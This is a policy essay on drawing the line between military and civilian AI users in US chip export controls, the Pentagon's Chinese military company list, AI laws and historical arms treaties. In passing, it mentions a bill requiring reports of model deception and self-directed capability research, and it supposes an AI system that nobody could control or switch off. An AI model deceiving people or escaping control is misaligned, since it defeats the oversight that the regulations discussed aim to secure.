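US law tries to separate military from civilian users in its rules on who may buy American AI chips and in a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". The government mostly dropped the distinction from the chip rules in October 2022. It restored part of the distinction in January 2026 for some Nvidia chips, then in November 2026 added new limits based on where a customer has its headquarters. The Pentagon's list names individual companies, but the legal test for inclusion is very broad.

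### From the buyer's purpose to the buyer's country

An end-use control lets a company export a product unless the buyer is military or will use it for military ends. It allows ordinary trade to continue, but the seller has to find out who the customer is and what they plan to do with the product. That is hard with an AI chip because the buyer can resell it, rent it out over the internet, or use it to train a model that somebody else will run.

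In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to all of China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a "blanket presumption of denial" from that point. A seller needed a licence for any Chinese buyer and would probably not get one, so the same rule applied to an online retailer as to the PLA.

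The government justifies this approach by what models can do, regardless of who trains them. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest extension of the approach, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that large amounts of computing power can produce models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", including weapons development and cyber-espionage. If China's best models come from commercial labs, as McFaul and Bresnick believe, chips sold to those labs can help the PLA even if it never uses the chips itself.

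The PLA also wants its own American chips. McFaul and Bresnick published evidence of this from its procurement documents on April 20, 2026, two days before a congressional committee was to discuss bills to tighten the chip rules. The documents include the PLA laboratory's request for sixteen H100s. The laboratory could get DeepSeek and Qwen for free, so US law could withhold only the chips.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) covers a longer period and more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese businesses, published the study. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or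 A800.

The A800 is the more useful case for judging end-use controls. After Washington barred the A100 from China in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 to comply with the new limits and could sell it to Chinese customers for about a year. WireScreen found 70 procurement records for the A800 from that period. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58.

WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the country-wide limits did make buying harder. But its study also traces a network of 374 organisations, including shell companies and commercial middlemen. Nvidia can check its direct customers but will struggle to check who they sell to.

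### Permission to sell the H200

The Trump administration has changed its mind about limits on AI chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet the US limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports.

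Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, officials now review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule also brings back the end-use test as a condition for an exception to the country-wide limit.

An applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must also rule out their use in work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must explain how it checks its own customers, and the applicant must give the bureau a list of the remote users it expects in China and several other countries.

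Buyers that rent out computing power face further conditions. They may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. They also may not give a military user remote access to such a model. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a cloud company from publishing them. But it doesn't cover a lab that trains a model on its own chips and rents none of them out. If that lab publishes its model, the PLA can download it without anyone breaking the assurance about the chips.

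An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, but only to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims. It is harder to verify that the chips won't be put to military use, and for that the bureau relies on what the applicant and the buyer tell it, plus any checks it decides to make. The rule also caps the total computing power of each chip model sent to China at half of what US customers have received. Customs records can help enforce that cap even if no one knows what the chips are used for.

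In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, though most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

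Tencent has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since 2025, according to *阿里巴巴起诉美国涉军黑名单获法院支持* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik. While Tencent was on that list, the Commerce Department reportedly let it buy chips on condition that they not go to the military. Both decisions can be legal because the departments use different definitions, but they don't suggest that the government knows how to tell military from civilian users.

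In the third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would buy about 77,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. The PLA laboratory wanted sixteen, or about one in every 4,800, and even very good screening could miss an order that small.

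### Where the chip rules stand in December 2026

On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. China had been refusing most of the deliveries, though Washington had not withdrawn its approval, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told the outlet that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips.

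Two days later a new US rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted American chips by renting time on them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. That is far more than sixteen chips but well below the scale of a frontier training run, since 750 H100s at full speed would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

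There is one civilian exemption, for commercial recommender systems. A data center abroad can help a Chinese shop suggest shoes to its customers without this licence, but needs one to train the shop's large language model. In 2022 officials stopped trying to pick out the military users among China's chip buyers. Now they are picking out a civilian use that they consider harmless, which is easier because a recommender system does a narrow job. (The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" throughout the rule, because of an executive order on terminology. It does not mean AI far beyond human ability.)

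Country-wide limits also hit companies with no military business, and they may speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Still, officials can usually find out where a company is headquartered, but they have no comparable way to find out what it will do with a chip next year. If the aim is to keep large amounts of computing power from the PLA, the country-wide approach is cruder but more workable.

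### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation law for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The appeals court in Washington explains in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), its decision on the drone maker DJI, that a listed company can't contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. It also loses access to some Energy Department money and may lose customers. Listing is not an export ban, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that companies dealing with a listed firm may also face risks under the export rules on military end users.

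A company qualifies if it does commercial business and is either tied to the PLA or certain other state bodies, or a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Any one of several facts can make it a contributor, including that it:

- knowingly receives Chinese government assistance through science and technology efforts begun by the country's "military industrial planning apparatus"
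- is affiliated with the PLA, the industry ministry, the defence industry regulator or the commission that supervises state-owned companies
- holds the government title "Single Champion"
- is in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone

Congress added several of these criteria in 2024, including the title and affiliation with the PLA. A company can meet most of them without selling anything to the PLA. The Pentagon (2026) calls Qihoo 360 a contributor partly because of its affiliation with the industry ministry, which oversees much of China's technology sector.

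The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022. It later explained that China's economic planning agency had named DJI a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies, and that the agency has links to the military. DJI was one of 1,636 such centers. In court, the company denied receiving any assistance through the title and pointed out that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were not on the list, although it said they had the same status and made products with military applications.

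On August 14, 2026, the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's evidence of assistance. It also held that the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every similar company before it lists one. But the Pentagon had blacked out all but the heading of its explanation of how DJI "contributes" to the defence industry. The lower court had filled this gap with evidence from elsewhere in the file. The appeals court said it shouldn't have, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the agency's own reasons. It sent this point back to the lower court, which can look at the classified explanation.

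The appeals court also left open whether the law requires a separate finding that a company contributes. Both sides agreed that it does, so the judges assumed so for this case. If the law does not require that finding, a qualifying subsidy alone might make a company a contributor, even if its products have no military value. The Pentagon put DJI on the June 2026 list for new reasons, including a "Single Champion" title.

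**Hesai** makes lidar, sensors that measure distance with lasers, mostly for cars. In July 2025 a district judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of the company, citing lidar's military potential and Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies, according to the trade site EVMagz. If military potential counts for much, the test could cover many technology companies. The appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2026, in another opinion by Garcia (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance and Best Value Awards* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process when it relisted the company.

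DJI had also made a due process argument and lost. Its lawyers argued that the listing largely shut it out of its business, which is difficult to show for a company with most of the world's consumer drone market. They gave up the separate argument that automatic exclusion from Pentagon contracts is itself an injury. Hesai's win obliges the Pentagon to follow a fairer procedure but doesn't settle whether Hesai helps the PLA.

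A third company, the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec, had more success disputing the facts. On August 7 a judge temporarily stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the company's listing after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, Ropes & Gray (2026) reports. Courts therefore check the Pentagon's evidence and procedure, but Congress decides how broad the test for listing is, and has broadened it.

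### Alibaba and Baidu

In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the Pentagon to add more companies to its list, including makers of large AI models. The Pentagon announced a new list in February 2026, withdrew it, and published almost the same one in June, according to DLA Piper (2026). The June list included Alibaba and Baidu, the search company that makes the Ernie models.

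Alibaba sued that month. It says that it is not a military company and takes no part in military-civil fusion. On October 26 it won a preliminary injunction, but only against a related restriction, a new law that barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also worked for a listed Chinese firm (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Washington lobbyists had begun dropping Chinese clients.

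The judge did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list, according to Ifeng's *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (2026). After an earlier temporary order in the same case, the Pentagon told purchasing officers in a July memo, *Class Deviation* (2026), to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company "for all other purposes". Alibaba therefore remains listed, as does Baidu.

### An exercise: exchanging the countries

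Suppose China had a law worded like Section 1260H, with the two countries swapped, and applied it to OpenAI. The comparison is limited because some of the criteria describe Chinese institutions with no real American equivalent.

| Criterion with the countries exchanged | OpenAI's position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Does commercial business | Sells ChatGPT to the public | Yes |
| Operates directly or indirectly in China | Does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China | Probably not |
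| Knowingly receives government assistance through military science and technology efforts | The Pentagon pays it to develop prototypes | Probably |
| Is affiliated with the armed forces | Its contract lets it place engineers in military commands | Arguable |
| Is affiliated with the body that supervises state-owned companies | No equivalent body, and no completed deal for a government stake | No |
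| Holds a "Single Champion" title | No equivalent title | No |
| Is in or affiliated with a military-civil fusion zone | No equivalent zone | No |
| Contributes to the defence industrial base | Agreed to supply classified networks | Yes |

OpenAI would probably count as a contributor, since meeting one of the five criteria in the middle of the table is enough. Its lawyers could fairly reply that the Pentagon is paying for work, while DJI's title brought subsidies and tax breaks. But OpenAI's money comes directly from the Pentagon for military research, and DJI's alleged benefits came through a civilian planning agency. A court as deferential to officials as the one in DJI's case might well count the Pentagon money as assistance.

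OpenAI would probably stay off the list because it does so little in China. That reason would not apply to Nvidia, another supplier for the Pentagon's classified work, which sold China $2.4 billion of chips in one quarter. Anthropic would be an odd case because it was building prototypes for the Pentagon in 2025 but had been officially designated a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain by March 2026.

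The exercise doesn't make OpenAI an arm of the US military. The criteria work well for finding companies with ties to a state, which most successful defence suppliers have, but much less well for identifying companies that a military controls.

### How different are the two systems?

The US and China differ most in what a company can do when it disagrees with its government. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, winning one case and losing another. The Chinese companies Hesai, WuXi AppTec and Alibaba have also won rulings against the Pentagon. No Chinese company is publicly known to have won a similar case against the PLA.

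US companies also have a stronger right to refuse military work than Chinese companies do, though refusing can have consequences, as Anthropic found. A few Chinese companies have withheld data from officials, but it is unknown whether Alibaba or DeepSeek could refuse to build something for the PLA.

Ownership distinguishes the Chinese and US arms industries more clearly than it distinguishes the two countries' AI developers. State-owned firms still receive most of the money from the PLA's published AI contracts, but Alibaba has shareholders around the world. The Pentagon's reasons for listing DJI include an *indirect* affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned companies. If Washington took five percent stakes in AI companies, as Altman has reportedly suggested, it would be harder for it to treat such distant links as a sign of military control.

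In both the US and China, technology now flows mainly from companies to the armed forces. American developers mostly supply the military with closed models under contracts, which leave records that journalists, senators and judges can demand to see. A PLA unit that downloads an open model may leave no such record.

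## How do existing AI laws exempt militaries?

The US government tries to identify military users among Chinese companies so that it can restrict them. Legislators who write general AI laws also have to separate military from civilian users, but they do so to exempt armed forces. Their laws make this distinction in different ways, and the differences matter most to a company that sells the same model to both an army and the public.

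### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It prohibits some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Article 2(3), reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems to the extent that companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

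The exemption therefore depends on what the AI is used for, not on who makes or uses it. Targeting software that a private company makes for an army is exempt, while an AI system that a defence ministry used to run a public museum probably would not be.

The word "exclusively" restricts suppliers much more than armies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, a system that a supplier markets for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, and the supplier has to make it comply. An army that buys such a system, or an ordinary civilian product, can still use it for military purposes without following the Act.

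Suppose a company develops facial recognition software for an army, which uses it to spot known fighters near a base. The Act does not apply to the software or the sale. A year later, a city's police force wants the same software for its street cameras.

The army can use military software without complying with the EU AI Act, but the Act applies if the police use the same software, and its recital says this includes temporary use. The police would then have to make sure that the software complied, and so would the company if it had marketed the software to them. If the software performs live facial recognition, the police might hardly be able to use it. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary of European Commission guidance, explains that police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with limited exceptions.

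*Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that this check comes too late because by then regulators can't fully examine how the developer collected its data or trained the model. A police force is even less able to find out, especially if the training data is classified.

The police could also avoid the AI Act by describing their work as national security. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out that EU law defines national security and public security in similar terms, and that terrorism can fall under both. The EU's top court separates them by how serious and immediate the threat is, which a company can't know when it starts selling a product. The Commission wants a narrow reading of the exemption, but national authorities will apply it first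 and may disagree.

Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers with both military and civilian customers to need at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. They could instead sell the compliant system to everyone, and Vogiatzoglou suspects that building systems only for the exempt market may not be profitable.

### Does the exemption cover general-purpose models?

Under the Act, a system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. The European Commission gives the example of an AI agent, which typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The definition of a general-purpose model quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however the developer sells them.

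Makers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the maker must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the European Commission.

The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers only "AI systems", while the Act's research exemptions cover "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a developer that sells a model to the public keeps all its duties for that model, even if militaries also use it. This is probably true even if the military exemption is read to include models, since public sale is not an exclusively military purpose.

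The law is less clear about a version made only for an army, such as one trained to refuse fewer requests. Read literally, it would still impose duties on a developer that put that version on the EU market, because no exemption mentions military models. A defence ministry's lawyers could reply that the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and that it would be strange to exempt a military chatbot but regulate the model inside it. Legislators may also have left out military models by accident, since drafts already contained a military exemption in 2022, before the duties for general-purpose models were added.

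The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 of the AI Act in July but left the military exemption unchanged. It will probably take a court case to settle the question the exemption leaves open.

The military exemption affects limits on training less than it appears to, because the EU AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. An army that trained a model for its own use and didn't sell it would have no model duties under the Act, even without the exemption.

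### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains three exemptions (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. It also doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

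Where the treaty applies, its obligations depend first on who is acting. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to private companies working on their behalf. For other companies, governments can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". A lab may therefore face stricter rules when it builds a model for a welfare ministry than when it builds one for private customers. It faces no rules under this treaty when it builds one for a defence ministry.

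The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI treaty says the treaty covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended purposes are unrelated to national security. The report also shows that the defence exemption came from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes defence from all its work, rather than from a decision about AI.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", but quotes it as covering "national interests". The signed text covers only national *security* interests, and its condition about international law still applies.

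When the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance in August 2025, it also limited both to the non-military domain. Neither can make binding rules. The limit will be awkward for the panel's scientists, because findings about how well a frontier model can hack into computers are relevant to both armies and banks.

### China

Chinese legislators leave military data and networks to the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA. Under Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law, the commission writes its own rules for protecting military data, and the Cybersecurity Law has a similar clause for military networks. The commission must base its data rules on the Data Security Law, so the law transfers authority to the commission more than it exempts the military. But outsiders can't easily check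 what rules the PLA follows.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't need a military exemption to leave out most military use, because they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek has to follow them when it runs a public chatbot, but a PLA unit that runs the same model on its own network does not, and neither does a factory that uses it internally.

The separate regime for military data is hard to reconcile with military-civil fusion. If a drone company collects images under a PLA contract and wants to use them to improve its commercial drones, someone has to decide whether the images are military data.

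### US state laws and the Latta amendment

American states have passed laws on frontier developers, but the US Constitution bars them from regulating the Pentagon directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But the "catastrophic risks" they must plan for do not include risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

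SB 53's contract clause is narrow. If a model misbehaved on a classified network in a way the law would normally require its developer to report, but the developer's Pentagon contract forbade disclosure, the developer would follow the contract. It would still have to publish its framework and report incidents involving its public chatbot. However, the Pentagon and its supplier write the contract, so they have some say in how much of the law applies to them.

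New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also put their duties on large developers, not on the developers' military customers.

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed letting AI companies slow down together. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let two or more "non-Federal entities" agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce certain serious risks, provided they first notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission.

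The amendment has no exception for military contracts, so the Pentagon's suppliers could in principle agree to postpone models it was expecting. The listed risks include AI that substantially helps someone develop or deploy an "offensive cyber weapon", with no exception for American weapons. The amendment addresses national security mainly in terms of foreign threats, such as the theft or military use of AI by a "covered nation", a category that includes China.

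Latta's protection would cover only antitrust law. It would not release a company from a contract to supply the Pentagon or from an order under the Defense Production Act.

### Bills that bind only the military

Two senators have proposed limits on the Pentagon's use of AI that would not apply to civilian users, the opposite of a military exemption. Their proposal would restrict what the military may do with AI, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill on superintelligence would restrict how powerful a model may be.

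Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or run lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The last two uses are close to the two that Anthropic refused. Her office's summary of the bill begins by urging the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". It presents the surveillance ban as reinforcing existing law, whereas Anthropic argued that existing law had gaps.

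Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Senate bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, covers the same three areas in more detail. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to link an American's identity across datasets, map the person's routines, assign a threat score or keep a dossier, unless federal law expressly authorised it and officials had a documented reason. These surveillance limits would have exceptions for cyber defence, specific threats to military staff or bases, and people who consent. The bill would still allow autonomous weapons to defend a base or ship against incoming attacks if an operator could step in.

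The Pentagon would need written approval from a very senior official before using AI to support lethal targeting or for certain other high-risk work. It would normally have to tell Congress at least 15 days before first deploying a new category of such AI, though in extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours afterwards.

Gillibrand's bill would also impose duties on companies through their contracts. Suppliers of frontier models would have to report stolen model weights within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour, including deception and "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems", within seven days. Read literally, the duty applies to any model the supplier develops, so OpenAI might have to tell the Pentagon about a commercial model that the military had never used. But the defence secretary would decide which models count as frontier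 models, and a secretary who disliked the law could keep that list short.

Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Neither would limit training, so the Pentagon could still build or commission a model of any size.

### Purpose, actor or contract

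| Rule | What decides who is covered | One model sold to the public and an army |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose | The developer keeps its duties, and military use is exempt |
| Council of Europe treaty | Actor, then purpose | Civilian uses are covered, and defence is not |
| UN panel and dialogue | Purpose | They can discuss only the civilian side |
| Chinese data and network laws | Who has authority over the data or network | The company follows civilian rules, and the Central Military Commission makes the PLA's |
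| California's SB 53 | Developer's size, then any federal contract | The developer complies unless its federal contract strictly conflicts |
| Latta amendment | Actor | Companies may agree to delay the model, even if the army wants it |
| Slotkin and Gillibrand bills | Actor | Military use is restricted, and public use is not |

These tests give different answers for a private lab that trains a very large model under a classified military contract. Under a purpose test, the lab is exempt as long as the work is purely military. But the purpose can change after training. If the lab later sold a version to the public, regulators would have to examine a model whose development they had been unable to monitor.

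If a law applies based on who develops the model, a rule for private companies covers a lab whoever its customer is, but the army could avoid the rule by hiring the same engineers and training the model itself. A test based on the contract is the easiest to apply, since someone can read the contract, but also the easiest to exploit, because the people who want the exemption write the contract.

### Why governments exempt their armed forces

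European governments defend the military exemption in the EU AI Act partly on constitutional grounds. Recital 24 cites the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This is a strong argument within the EU, where governments would be very unlikely to let a European regulator inspect their military laboratories, but it doesn't explain why a national parliament should exempt its own army.

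The recital also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities. That is reasonable for targeting, which the laws of war already govern, but much less convincing for frontier training, because those laws regulate how armies fight and don't limit how capable a model an army may build.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military AI is governed, because in practice suppliers must meet armies' procurement, certification and operational standards. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that this was enough for systems that keep changing. Both could be right, since military standards are mainly meant to ensure that a product works for the army, and a system that meets them can still harm the people it is used to watch.

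The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the draft Act did not make clear whether the exemption covered companies that develop military AI on their own initiative. The exemption in the final version covers them, provided the AI's purpose is exclusively military.

The exemption may also conflict with earlier rulings by the EU's top court. Vogiatzoglou explains that in 2020 the court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU law still applied where a government imposed obligations on private firms. Almost all frontier models come from private firms, so a court that applied this approach to the AI Act could shrink the exemption considerably. But the 2020 ruling was about duties that governments imposed on companies, and the court might treat a company that voluntarily sells software to an army differently.

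*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that leaving purely military AI unregulated could greatly increase geopolitical risks. It proposes a separate European agreement on military AI that borrows the EU AI Act's risk categories. Governments might find this easier to accept than losing the exemption, since they would write the rules for their own armies instead of submitting to a civilian regulator.

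A separate agreement would still have to deal with companies that do both military and civilian work. Besliu gives the example of Indra, a Spanish company that leads a €13.5 million EU-funded project to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also sells AI for modernising civilian infrastructure, and it has not explained what stops tools or knowledge from moving between the two. No single EU institution tracks such systems after the funding ends.

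Military exemptions do limited damage when the danger comes from a particular use of AI. The ban on live facial recognition by police protects travellers at a railway station even if an army uses the same software at a base. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence worry that someone will build a system nobody can control, and such a system would be no safer if an army built it.

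## How have arms treaties separated civilian from military uses?

Legislators who exempt armed forces from AI laws mainly want to regulate civilians, whereas arms treaties restrict armies. Treaty negotiators try not to damage the civilian industries that use the same technology.

Since the First World War, negotiators have drawn the line between civilian and military uses in two main ways. Some treaty rules are based on purpose, so the same chemical or reactor is legal for one use and illegal for another. Others are based on danger, and ban or control anything powerful enough, regardless of who owns it or why they want it.

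### Why some technologies are harder to control

The superpowers managed to limit long-range missiles but not anti-satellite weapons. Dual use can't explain the difference, because almost every weapon shares technology with civilian products. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain it with two variables in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

**Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether manufacturers make both versions in the same way, where users put them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks just like one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors need to see much more to tell the plants apart.

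**Integration** is how widely armies and businesses use a technology. Nuclear technology is important but has few uses, and its owners keep it separate from their other work, while aircraft and ships have hundreds of uses. The more uses a technology has, the more an inspector can learn about things the treaty doesn't cover, and the less willing governments are to allow inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe find that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart (low distinguishability) and the technology is widely used in both sectors (high integration). They call this combination the "dead zone", because inspectors would need to see a great deal and governments would find it too risky to show them.

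The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, but three rounds of talks failed. One problem was telling weapons from civilian spacecraft. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspectors could in principle have checked what each spacecraft was for, but this would have meant disclosing a lot about satellites, which by then guided weapons, gathered intelligence and served shipping companies. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such disclosure could "create an unacceptable risk".

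Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 military technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. Five cases fell into the dead zone. Governments signed a treaty on only one of these, biological weapons, and that treaty has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe code 23 of the 29 cases as strongly supporting the theory. One of the 23 is motor vehicles, but they list no agreement that governments considered for that case. If nobody tried to ban military trucks, the lack of a ban is poor evidence about inspections.

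Civilian and military versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Nobody had made these changes to help arms control, but governments could deliberately separate civilian and military technologies in a similar way.

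AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and both sectors will use AI for almost everything. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which would be of little use against a system that nobody could switch off.

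### Germany's speed limit for civil aircraft

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, and until May 1922 the Allies also tried to stop it from building civil aircraft. They then had to decide which aircraft counted as civil. An aircraft's history was little help in deciding, since 122 of the 135 civil aircraft that the Allies had approved by March 1921 were former military machines, according to *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, a history of German aircraft registration (Vocke, 2019).

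In April 1922 the Allies defined military aeroplanes by their performance. Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from that July, gives a French minister's summary of the limits. An aeroplane was military if it could fly at 170 kilometres an hour, climb to 4,000 metres, carry more than 600 kilograms or fly without a pilot.

The Allies required German civil aircraft to stay within performance limits, including one on speed, but did not apply these limits to their own. According to Hansard (1923), the record of the British parliament, a British aircraft entering Germany was civil if it was "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type".

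German manufacturers had to send an Allied committee a description of each new aircraft before they built it. The committee checked each design against the limits and inspected the factories. Germany also had to register its aircraft factories, machines, pilots and student pilots, and could stock only as many spare engines as its civil aircraft needed.

Because the committee did not have to guess what an aircraft was for, the rules were easy to apply and sometimes absurd. In November 1922 the Staaken E 4/20, a four-engined airliner for 12 to 18 passengers, was scrapped. Vocke explains that the Allies objected mainly to its top speed of more than 200 kilometres an hour, since the best fighters of 1920 were hardly faster. The Allies also ordered the destruction of long-obsolete wartime aircraft.

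In *German Aircraft* (Papers Past), the director of the German manufacturers' association complained that no sharp distinction yet existed between military and civil aircraft. He also argued that weak engines were dangerous because pilots need reserve power in bad weather. He had a commercial interest, but the safety argument is reasonable. Vaynman and Volpe class military and civil aircraft as easy to distinguish for the whole period since 1903, which seems to overstate how easy it was in the early 1920s.

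The restrictions kept Germany short of military aircraft. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, found that the German armed forces had few before 1930. The army had 70 in 1931. But Germany preserved its skills through manufacturers that opened plants in countries such as Russia, Sweden and Switzerland, and through a German base in Lipetsk, Russia, where about 120 fighter pilots trained.

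The performance rules lapsed in 1926. Germany announced its new air force in 1935 with more than 1,800 aircraft, according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*. Britain and France had known a good deal about German rearmament, and Burns and Urquidi blame their failure to enforce the treaty more than any failure to detect violations.

### Dangerous or safe

In early 1946 the US government asked a small committee to work out how countries could use atomic energy without an arms race. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, led its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

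The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, gave up on separating military from civilian atomic work. It said that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". An inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the uranium, and the owners might change their minds later.

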